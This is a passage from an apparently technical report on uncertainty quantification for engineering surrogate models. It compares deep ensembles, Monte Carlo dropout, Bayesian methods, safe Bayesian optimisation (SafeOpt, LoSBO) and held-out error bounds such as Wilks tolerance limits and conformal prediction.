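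Many researchers describe the method as approximate Bayesian inference. In Bayesian inference, the posterior is the probability distribution over the network's weights given the training data. It is usually too hard to compute, so variational inference searches for the closest match within a simpler family of distributions. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that training with dropout can be interpreted as variational inference. In the simpler family, each set of weights is either close to its learned value or close to zero, and the dropout rate determines how often it is close to zero. Each run with different units switched off is then a draw from the approximate posterior.

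One objection to interpreting dropout as Bayesian is that the user normally chooses the dropout rate. A real posterior narrows as data accumulate, but a fixed dropout rate does not change. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, a dropout rate of 10% and a mean prediction of 100. Each run gives either 0 or 111, so the standard deviation is 33, whether the model has learned from ten readings or ten million. A large network can learn to compensate for missing units, which weakens the effect, but the spread still depends on the chosen rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more plausible to interpret dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights, at least when the rate isn't tuned to the training data. Nemani and colleagues add that the method gives users no way to state their prior knowledge, and that some researchers found it does not converge to the true posterior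 where the exact answer is known.

Concrete dropout answers part of this objection by learning a separate dropout rate for each layer during training. In Chavare's crash study, it did much better than the ensemble on coverage, with bands that contained the true position at every moment of all five simulations. It also needed only one training run instead of ten. However, its bands were wider, averaging 13.8 mm compared with the ensemble's 7.7 mm, and its prediction error was larger, at 4.5% compared with 2.9%.

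Tangsali and colleagues found the opposite ranking with closely related software. On new fastbacks, concrete dropout's uncorrected intervals had 51% coverage, compared with 68% for the ensemble. One possible reason is that Chavare started the dropout rates at 10% instead of 5% and gave ten times the weight to a training term that stops the rates from falling to zero. This is hard to confirm because the two studies also used different loss functions and physics. Whatever the reason, an engineer can't assume that one method's intervals will be wider or more reliable than another's on a new problem. Wu and colleagues likewise found that ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks produced different uncertainty bands from the same nuclear simulation data.

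Another way to reduce computation is to reuse the networks from cross-validation, each trained on a different subset of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) finds that, in image segmentation (outlining objects in images), disagreement between these networks reflects differences in their training data as well as epistemic uncertainty. It therefore recommends a true deep ensemble when users need to detect failures or decide which cases to refer to a person.

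### Battery life and turbofan engines

Nemani and colleagues compared a deep ensemble with other methods on two problems in equipment life. One of these, SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), is a single network designed to give distant inputs different internal representations. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, so its uncertainty rises with distance from the training data.

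In the battery study, the models had to predict how many charging cycles a lithium-ion cell would last before its capacity fell to 80% of the nominal value. They used data only from the first 100 cycles, when most cells show little wear. The input was how the curve of discharge capacity against voltage changed between cycles 10 and 100. The training set had 41 cells. The 128 test cells were split into three groups, and the second and third groups differed substantially from the training cells.

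The ensemble had 15 networks, and Monte Carlo dropout used 15 runs with a dropout rate of 10%. The table gives averages over ten repetitions of the whole procedure. The calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed confidence. Lower values are better for all three measures.

| Test cells | Measure | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | SNGP | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
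| Group 1 (43) | Root-mean-square error, cycles | 137 | 150 | 148 | 141 |
| | Negative log-likelihood | 5.4 | 14.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| | Calibration error | 10.5% | 24.4% | 21.5% | 6.9% |
| Group 2 (40) | Root-mean-square error, cycles | 205 | 194 | 249 | 319 |
| | Negative log-likelihood | 5.7 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| | Calibration error | 13.5% | 9.5% | 12.7% | 10.4% |
| Group 3 (45) | Root-mean-square error, cycles | 184 | 195 | 259 | 407 |
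| | Negative log-likelihood | 5.7 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| | Calibration error | 9.8% | 22.6% | 9.3% | 8.0% |

The ensemble had the best log-likelihood on every group. It was more accurate than dropout, but the difference was small compared with the variation between repetitions, which was 47 cycles for the ensemble on the third group. The Gaussian process fitted the training cells perfectly but made the largest errors on the two unfamiliar groups. It still had the lowest calibration error on two of the three groups, because its stated uncertainty was also large.

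Dropout's poor log-likelihood is partly due to its lack of a noise estimate, not just to how it creates its spread. Each network in the ensemble predicted a noise variance, but the dropout network predicted only a single value, so its intervals left out aleatoric uncertainty. Nemani and colleagues consider this the main reason for the ensemble's better uncertainty estimates. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well dropout would do if it also predicted a noise variance.

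The turbofan study used simulated aircraft engines that ran until failure under realistic flight conditions. The models received 20 measurements at a time, such as altitude, fan speed and temperatures inside the engine, and predicted the engine's remaining useful life in cycles. Nemani and colleagues trained the models on six engines and tested them on three others. They left out the Gaussian process because the dataset was too large for it.

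| Test engine | Measure | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 11 | Root-mean-square error, cycles | 8.5 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| | Negative log-likelihood | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| | Calibration error | 15.1% | 19.6% | 15.9% |
| Unit 14 | Root-mean-square error, cycles | 7.4 | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| | Negative log-likelihood | 2.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| | Calibration error | 5.8% | 25.1% | 13.0% |
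| Unit 15 | Root-mean-square error, cycles | 4.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| | Negative log-likelihood | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| | Calibration error | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.5% |

The ensemble was the most accurate on all three engines and again had the best log-likelihood. All the methods performed worse early in an engine's life, when wear was just beginning, and the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were higher then, as expected from the safety argument.

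However, the ensemble was underconfident on the batteries, while all the methods tended to be overconfident on the engines, especially on unit 11. An ensemble may therefore be underconfident for one kind of equipment and overconfident for another. Three test engines are also too few to show how the ensemble would perform across a fleet.

### The debate over ensembles since 2019

Much of the reputation of deep ensembles comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), in which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained classifiers on images, text and online advertising data, then altered the test data more and more severely. For the larger image datasets, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the changes grew, but ensembles usually declined the least. An ensemble of five networks was enough for most of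 the benefit.

However, a Bayesian network did best on altered images of handwritten digits, and Monte Carlo dropout overtook the ensemble on the most heavily altered advertising data. Recalibrating a single network on familiar data worked well for familiar cases but poorly after large changes to the data.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, questioned whether disagreement between networks explains the advantage of ensembles. An image classifier's probabilities already reflect some uncertainty, and disagreement within an ensemble adds to it. Both the individual networks' uncertainty and their disagreement were higher on unfamiliar images. But among images with the same level of individual uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones, so it added little warning beyond what the individual networks already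 gave. This held for many architectures, and a single larger network could match the benefits of an ensemble.

Ovadia and colleagues had tried networks with twice as many filters and found no improvement under medium or large changes, so a larger network cannot always replace an ensemble. Abe and colleagues' result may also not carry over to engineering surrogates such as the car networks, which did not predict variance individually, so disagreement between them was the only available warning.

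The apparent advantage of ensembles shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated, according to 2021 work by Rahaman and Thiery cited in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend ensembles on theoretical grounds. They divide epistemic uncertainty into a part that comes from the randomness of training and a part that comes from the particular sample of data. To measure both parts, they repeatedly reweighted the training examples and trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset.

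The part due to the data sample was always smaller than the part due to training randomness. It was 11% as large on one set of small photographs, 30% on the much larger ImageNet collection, 37% on news articles and 66% on skin-lesion images. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered 84 to 98% of the part due to training randomness. This helps explain why varying only the random start works as well as it does.

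The skin-lesion dataset was the smallest, with 900 training images. Many engineering datasets are smaller, so an ensemble may miss more of the uncertainty when trained on them. Jain and Bates's proof also applies only in the limit of large datasets and assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true process exactly. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover physics that is absent from both the training data and the model.

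## Bayesian methods

A Bayesian method starts from every model in some class, such as all straight lines or all possible settings of a network's weights, and calculates from the data how probable each one is. Its prediction is the average of all these models' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. A deep ensemble instead averages the predictions of a handful of trained networks, counting each equally.

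The safety argument for Bayesian methods assumes that the model class contains a model that describes the real system, that the probabilities the engineer assigns before seeing the data are reasonable, and that the calculation is accurate. If all three assumptions hold, 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of cases, averaged over the systems that the initial probabilities describe. This is true even with very little data, when engineers most need it. But any of the assumptions can fail, often without any sign of it in the intervals.

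### From prior to prediction

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D for the data. Bayes' rule is:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution over the parameters before the data arrive. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the observed data if the parameters are θ. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(D), a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior, p(θ | D). The predictive distribution for a new value y at input x averages the predictions of all the models:

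p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Suppose a plant buys a new type of bearing. The average life of earlier types was about 100 weeks, with a standard deviation of 20 weeks between types, and the engineer uses this as the prior for the new type's average life. Bearings of the same type vary with a standard deviation of 15 weeks. The first one tested lasts only 70 weeks. For normal distributions, the inverse variances add:

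1/20² + 1/15² = 1/12²

The posterior standard deviation is therefore 12 weeks. The posterior mean is 81 weeks, the average of 100 and 70 weighted by their inverse variances. The predictive standard deviation for the life of the next bearing combines 12 weeks of epistemic uncertainty with 15 weeks of aleatoric uncertainty, giving √(12² + 15²), or about 19 weeks.

If the engineer had used a prior standard deviation of 5 weeks instead of 20, the same test would give an average life of 97 weeks, with a standard deviation of only 4.7 weeks. That error is unsafe because it overestimates the life. After nine tests averaging 70 weeks, the original prior would hardly matter, since the posterior mean would be 72 weeks.

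*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues, 2026) justifies the Bayesian approach with a theorem by Richard Cox. The theorem assumes that degrees of belief are real numbers, that they agree with ordinary logic when everything is certain, and that equivalent lines of reasoning give the same answer. Cox showed that such beliefs must follow the rules of probability. This is a good reason to update beliefs with Bayes' rule, but it guarantees only consistency, so an engineer who starts with a narrow prior can follow the rule and still be wrong.

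### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions. It treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between each pair of values. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the prior variance, and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the function can change. The function has almost equal values at inputs much closer together than ℓ and almost unrelated values at inputs much further apart.

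The prediction from one exact measurement takes only a few lines to derive. Let the prior mean be 0 and the prior variance 1, and write k for the covariance between the function's value f(x₁) at the measured input and its value f(x) at a new one. Split the new value into two parts:

f(x) = k f(x₁) + r

The covariance of r with f(x₁) is k − k = 0. Uncorrelated jointly normal variables are independent, so r is independent of the measurement. The variance of f(x) is 1, so r has variance 1 − k². Once the engineer has measured f(x₁) = y₁, the prediction at x has mean k·y₁ and variance 1 − k².

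At a distance of 1 from the measurement, a length scale of 1 gives k = exp(−1/2) = 0.61 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.37) = 0.80. If the engineer wrongly sets the length scale to 3, k rises to exp(−1/18) = 0.95 and the standard deviation falls to 0.32.

Suppose the function is a safety margin and the measurement is 1. With the correct length scale, the model predicts a margin of 0.61 and a 22% chance that there is no margin. With the wrong length scale, it predicts a margin of 0.95 and a 0.2% chance that there is none. Over many such cases, the wrong model's 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 54% of the time. The wrong assumption about smoothness makes the model overconfident, and a single measurement can't reveal the mistake.

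For n noisy measurements with noise variance σ², the same reasoning gives:

mean = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

K holds the covariances between the measured inputs, k(x) holds their covariances with the new input, and y lists the measured values. The variance formula doesn't contain y, so a measurement far from the model's prediction gives intervals of the same width as one that matches it, unless the developer re-estimates the kernel's settings. Developers usually choose the settings that make the observed data most probable, which works less well when there are few data.

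Far from the data, k approaches zero, so the prediction returns to the prior mean and the standard deviation to its prior value. This is why Nemani and colleagues' Gaussian process became overconfident far from its eight measurements. Returning to the prior mean can also make a prediction unsafe. If the prior mean for the motor's temperature is the average of the readings, the predicted temperature eventually falls towards that average as the load increases.

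Engineers have used Gaussian processes as surrogates for slow simulations since the early 2000s. Wu and colleagues list nuclear applications, including predicting how components degrade and mapping radiation with a mobile robot. According to Nemani and colleagues, designers mostly use a Gaussian process's variance to choose which simulation to run next, and rarely check whether the variance is accurate. This practice is reasonable when every prediction lies within fixed design limits and a full simulation follows, but it provides little evidence that the variance can support a safety margin.

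### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights, typically an independent normal distribution with mean zero for each weight. Its predictive distribution is an integral over thousands or millions of weights, so developers approximate the posterior.

Variational inference, of which Monte Carlo dropout is arguably one form, adjusts a distribution q(θ) from a simple family to maximise:

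E_q[ln p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

The first term increases as q fits the data better, and the second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior. The most common family treats the weights as independent, which leaves out correlations between them. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation of 0.44. If the prediction is the sum of the two weights, its true standard deviation is 1.95, but the approximation gives 0.62, less than a third of the true value.

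The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and fits a normal distribution that matches the posterior's curvature at that point. It misses any other probable weights further away. If one set of weights predicts that the motor will be 22 degrees above room temperature at setting 6 and another, equally probable, predicts 28, a Laplace approximation around the first will give a small spread near 22.

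Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior by treating the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where more probable weights are lower down. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. With enough repetitions, the algorithm produces samples from the true posterior, but a finite run may miss some regions.

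Sampling the weights of a neural network can take an enormous amount of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 specialised processors to sample the weights of an image classifier. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step used the whole training set. The full run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. They intended the run as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

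On familiar images and film reviews, the sampled networks were more accurate than an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. The ensemble's predictive distributions were closer to the reference than those of standard variational inference. An engineer therefore can't assume that a method called Bayesian is closer to the true posterior than an ensemble.

Nuclear engineers use approximations that need less computation, such as variational inference. In *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains*, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2025) predict critical heat flux in rectangular channels, for which data are scarce. They first train an ordinary network on data from round tubes, then adjust its internal features to be similar for tubes and channels. Finally, they centre the priors of a Bayesian network on the first network's weights, rather than on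 zero, and train it on the channel data by variational inference. The method improved accuracy, but the prior is reasonable only to the extent that boiling in channels resembles boiling in tubes. Furlong and colleagues warn that transfer from a poorly matched source can make a model worse than one trained from scratch.

### Exact inference with the wrong model

The motor example shows why better computation can't fix a wrong model. Suppose an engineer assumes that temperature follows a straight line, uses a very wide prior for the line's two coefficients, and knows that the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. Exact Bayesian inference is then easy. Given the five readings at settings 0 to 4, the posterior for the temperature rise at setting 6 has a mean of 22.2 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.3 degrees.

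If the fan reaches its top speed at setting 4, the true value is 28 degrees, more than four standard deviations above the mean. When the five readings are repeated 100 times, the mean settles near 22 and the standard deviation falls to 0.13, so the true value is now about 45 standard deviations away. The posterior has concentrated on the best straight line, as it should, even though a straight line cannot describe this motor.

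A wider class of models helps if it includes the change in slope and gives it a reasonable prior probability. Both 22 and 28 degrees are then plausible given the data at settings 0 to 4, and the interval contains both. But the engineer has to either anticipate the change in slope or use a class flexible enough to include it anyway.

### When accurate averaging does worse than plain training

Accurate inference can also fail when the model class contains a good model. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that their networks, which took heavy computation to sample, were the least robust to distorted test images among the methods they compared. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. The Bayesian average classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated images correctly, compared with 69% for a single, conventionally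 trained network. On undistorted images, the Bayesian average was more accurate by over 5 percentage points.

They trace the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights on those pixels multiply zero, so they have no effect on the fit and their posterior is the same as their prior. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights sets them to zero. Bayesian averaging keeps their random values, which affect the prediction when noise makes the corner pixels grey.

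An engineering model might have an input for a bypass valve that was closed in every training run. Training then doesn't constrain the input's weight w, which is still drawn from the prior. If the valve opens to a setting v, the weight adds w·v to the calculation. In a linear model, these additions average out to zero, so the mean prediction stays the same and the spread grows, which is a sensible warning. But a typical unit in a neural network outputs zero when its input is negative. If w has a standard normal prior, the average of max(0, w·v) is about 0.4v, so the mean prediction can also change without any data to support the change. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem occurs whenever the training inputs have a fixed linear relationship that new inputs break. Gaussian processes usually avoid it.

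Methods that need less computation often avoid this problem too. In a deep ensemble, conventional training pushes each network's unused weights towards zero. Less accurate inference can therefore be more robust, so good results on unfamiliar data are not evidence that an approximation is close to the true posterior.

The proposed remedy is a new prior with a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on many distorted images, though they still did worse than a single ordinary network when the contrast changed. The prior is riskier in engineering, because ignoring a newly opened valve is dangerous if the valve diverts coolant, whereas a grey corner pixel can be ignored because it carries no information about the digit. The narrower prior would also remove the extra spread in the predictions, which the engineer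 might have taken as a warning.

Bayesian networks can detect unfamiliar inputs despite the accuracy results. In the first study, the sampled networks' confidence separated familiar images from two unfamiliar collections slightly better than an ensemble's did. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, the sampled networks scored 0.86 and 0.88, while the ensemble scored 0.85 on both. A method designed for detecting unfamiliar images scored 0.88 and 0.99.

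Researchers have also disputed whether the usual priors are adequate even for familiar data. Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks needed a "cold" posterior, artificially concentrated on the most probable weights, to match ordinary training. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attributed most of this effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples. Without augmentation, the standard posterior did well over a wide range of prior variances. Making the posterior colder improved robustness to noise in the first study, but in the second it helped little on average across all the distortions.

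### SafeOpt

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a hard test of these methods, because an overconfident interval can directly cause an accident. When an engineer tunes a controller on a running machine, for example, each trial takes time and a bad setting can break the machine, so the algorithm has to find a good setting without ever trying an unsafe one.

The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Researchers have applied it and its variants to robots, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation. In the basic version, a setting x is safe if its performance f(x) is at least h. The engineer supplies one or more settings that are already known to be safe, and a number L that limits how fast performance can change between settings. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

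1. Fit a Gaussian process to all the measurements so far, and calculate a lower and an upper bound, μ(x) ± βσ(x), for every setting on a grid.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if it is close enough to one already in the set. The lower bound at the old setting, minus L times the distance between the two, must be at least h.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might reveal further safe settings.
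4. Try whichever of these has the widest interval, and measure the result.

For example, if h is 3, the lower bound at a known setting is 5, and L is 4 per unit, then every setting within half a unit is safe. A variant popular in robotics doesn't use L and accepts any setting whose own lower bound is at least h.

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting. The proof requires the true function to stay within the bounds at every setting and step. Separate 95% intervals for each setting are not enough, for much the same reason as in the optimiser's curse. The machine's true function is also fixed, so an interval that is right on average over functions drawn from the prior may be wrong for this machine.

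The multiplier β therefore has to be larger than in an ordinary interval. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a modern version of the formula, which for small λ is:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

R bounds the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process, and K is the covariance matrix for the settings tried so far. B is an upper limit on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions associated with the kernel. Roughly, the norm is larger for functions that are large relative to the kernel's prior variance or change quickly relative to its length scale. With a squared-exponential kernel of prior variance 1 and length scale 1, a function that goes from +1 to −1 over a distance of 1 has a norm of at least 2.3. With a length scale of 3, the norm is at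 least 6.1.

The possible error depends strongly on the norm. In the earlier example with one exact measurement of 1, the standard deviation at a distance of 1 was 0.80. If the engineer knows only that the norm is at most 10, the true value there could differ from the prediction by up to 0.80 × √(10² − 1²), or 7.9, whereas an interval of two standard deviations extends only 1.6 from the prediction.

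### How common practice breaks the guarantee

Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the formula for β with a fixed number, typically 2, 3 or 4, or with another rule of thumb. The theorem no longer applies to these implementations.

To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. They set δ to 0.01, so the theorem allows unsafe trials in at most 1% of runs. The table shows the results, including those for LoSBO, the algorithm they propose as a fix. Final performance is how far the algorithm got from the safety limit towards the best possible value.

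| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
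| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

The formula kept every run safe when it used the correct norm. With a limit of 2.5, the failure rate averaged 0.9% across functions, but the theorem's 1% bound applies to each function separately, and the worst function's rate was 13 times that bound. An engineer with only one machine can't rely on the average, because they don't know which kind of function describes that machine.

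Violations also occurred when the Gaussian process's length scale was four times too long, which is the mistake in the earlier example.

Fiedler and colleagues accept that fixed multipliers have worked in published applications, but object that an engineer can't tune β by trial and error on a machine that must not fail. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) similarly says that such rules of thumb often invalidate the guarantee but may still make the algorithm usefully cautious. That caution may be enough for a robot that can fall over without damage.

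Using the correct formula is not enough, because engineers don't know the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Choosing a very large limit is not a good solution either, because an engineer can't tell what counts as very large without some idea of the true norm, and more than two-thirds of runs never got started when the limit was twice the true norm.

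### A limit on the slope

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It needs the slope limit L, which SafeOpt already used, and a number E that the measurement error never exceeds. After measuring y at setting x, it adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if:

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here d is the distance between the two settings. The true value at x is at least y − E, and performance can't fall by more than L times d, so the true value at x′ is at least h. If L and E are right, every trial is guaranteed to be safe. The Gaussian process still determines which safe setting to try next, but errors in it may only slow the search, not make it dangerous. The developer can therefore tune β freely.

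LoSBO's zero violations follow from the proof, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the functions themselves and added 10%. The experiments show that the method can explore well, although no theorem guarantees that it will. They don't show that engineers can find L for a real machine. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.

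Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. In their example, each step multiplies any deviation by a controller setting a. After 100,000 steps, a deviation has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 if a is 0.9999 and grown by about the same factor if a is 1.0001. The slope can be steepest at the edge of safety, and measurements from the safe side may provide little evidence of this.

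For most engineers, a limit on the function's slope is a better assumption than a limit on its RKHS norm. A slope limit has a physical meaning, such as the largest possible rise in temperature per unit of load, so a specialist can check or dispute it. Engineers have no comparable intuition about an RKHS norm.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers have kept the norm and tried to estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the optimisation, and Tokmak and colleagues extend the idea with a safety proof. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements, calculates their norms and uses one of the largest as B. It also works in small regions around the tested settings, where the norm may be lower than over the whole range.

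The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions. The algorithm also improved controllers in six simulated tasks and on a real pendulum without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often violated the limit in the simulations, for example by crashing a lunar lander.

The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem gives, with 99% confidence, at least an 89% chance that every trial is safe. It also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the true function, so the guarantee still depends on the second premise of the Bayesian argument, a reasonable prior.

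Later work has changed other parts of the method. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows for different kinds of measurement noise but still assumes a known norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for each iteration. An engineer needs to check whether such a guarantee covers one trial or the whole series, since a 1% risk per trial can add up to almost 20% over 20 trials.

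Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain why data alone can't determine the norm. The smoothest function through a finite set of points has a norm no larger than the true function's, because the true function may wiggle between the points. They therefore calculate this lower bound on denser and denser grids, and use a theorem about its convergence rate to estimate the value it approaches. For one-dimensional functions with a known norm, their estimated upper bound was at or above the true value in 15 of 16 cases and 0.002% too low in the other.

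They also tested a related estimate on a controller for a chemical reactor. Calculating the controller's next action is slow, so they replaced this calculation with a fast surrogate fitted to 50 points. The error bound held at every point they checked on a grid of 10,000.

The method needs exact values on a dense grid of inputs, all of which must be safe to sample. An engineer can meet these conditions when building a surrogate for a simulation or a slow controller, but not when tuning a real machine, where measurements are noisy and some settings on the grid might be unsafe. So far, the method is practical only for a few input variables, and it doesn't cover the squared-exponential kernel.

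## Bounds from held-out errors

Ensembles and Bayesian models calculate their own uncertainty, and the calculation can be wrong. Engineers can instead treat the model as a black box, record its errors on cases not used in training, and set a bound from the largest of those errors. Reactor engineers have long done this with tolerance limits, and machine-learning researchers do something very similar with conformal prediction. Neither method requires an accurate model or a bell-shaped error distribution, but both assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones.

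### Tolerance limits and Wilks's formula

A 95/95 tolerance limit comes from a procedure that has at least a 95% chance of producing a bound that covers at least 95% of all cases. The simplest such procedure uses the largest of 59 independent results as the bound.

The calculation is the same as for the 59 winners in Ma and Zhao's audit. Let Q be the unknown value that 95% of all results stay below. The largest of N results is too low only if all N are below Q, which has a chance of 0.95ᴺ. Wilks's formula requires this chance to be at most 5%. It is 5.1% for 58 results and 4.8% for 59, so 59 are needed. The formula is named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, who published work on tolerance limits in 1941. Covering 99% of cases with 95% confidence requires 299 results, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). Engineers can also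 use the second-largest result, which varies less from sample to sample, but they then need 93 results to cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence.

The German reactor safety institute GRS brought the formula into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. Analysts use it to study loss-of-coolant accidents. They run the simulation 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and check that the highest cladding temperature stays below the limit, typically 1,200 °C.

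Kaizer and colleagues describe how engineers bound a model's errors in predicting critical heat flux. Engineers divide each measured value by the predicted one, find a 95/95 lower limit for this ratio, and use the limit's reciprocal as the lowest acceptable margin ratio. If the ratios follow a normal distribution, the limit is the mean minus k standard deviations, where k comes from a published table. For 59 measurements, k is about 2.03, so a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.08 give a limit of 0.838. The calculated margin ratio must then be at least 1.194, which engineers would round up to 1.20.

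If the ratios are not normally distributed, engineers can use Wilks's method and take the smallest of the 59 as the lower limit. This usually raises the required margin. For a standard normal distribution, the true 95th percentile is 1.645, but *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) gives an estimate of 2.313 from 59 results. In the example, a lower limit 2.313 standard deviations below the mean raises the required margin ratio from 1.20 to 1.23.

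Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, object that the result is hard to repeat. They drew 1,000 samples of 59 values from a skewed distribution whose true 95th percentile is about 27.7. The largest value in each sample ranged from 22 to 132 and exceeded the true percentile in about 940 samples. This is roughly what the formula predicts, but two competent teams could report very different limits for the same reactor. A second set of 59 runs has a 50% chance of giving a higher maximum than the first.

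They prefer to count how many runs stay below the safety limit. If 99 of 100 do, for example, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible runs would. This avoids reporting an erratic maximum but, like Wilks's method, it can miss rare unsafe states. If 1% of a reactor's possible states are unsafe, 59 random runs have a 55% chance of missing all of them.

### Split conformal prediction

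Conformal prediction asks for a bound that covers the next case with a stated probability. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Train the model on the training set only, then leave it unchanged.
3. Calculate a score for each calibration case that is larger when the prediction is worse. For a two-sided interval, the score can be the absolute error. For a lower bound on remaining life, it can be the predicted life minus the actual life.
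4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the accepted chance of a miss.
5. For a new case, subtract this score from the prediction to get a lower bound, or add and subtract it to get an interval.

With 59 calibration cases and α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 60 = 57. With 19 cases, k is 19, so the bound uses the largest score. With fewer than 19, k is larger than n, so the method cannot give a finite 95% bound. A finite 99.9% bound needs at least 999 cases.

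The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this. If the new case's score were known, it could be placed in the sorted list with the other n. Barring ties, it would be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The bound fails only if that rank is above k, so:

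P(the bound holds) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

For 59 cases, this is 57/60, or exactly 95%. The argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate. A bad model has large calibration errors, so its interval is wide.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues knew of no one who had used conformal prediction in nuclear engineering. Researchers have since applied it to reactor quantities such as fuel swelling and the fraction of steam in the coolant.

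### Two bounds from the same 59 errors

Suppose a plant has records of 59 failed bearings that were not used to train its model. The model's three largest overestimates of their life were 21, 24 and 31 weeks. For a new bearing with a predicted life of 120 weeks, the conformal bound subtracts the 57th smallest error (21 weeks) to give 99 weeks, and the tolerance limit subtracts the largest (31 weeks) to give 89 weeks.

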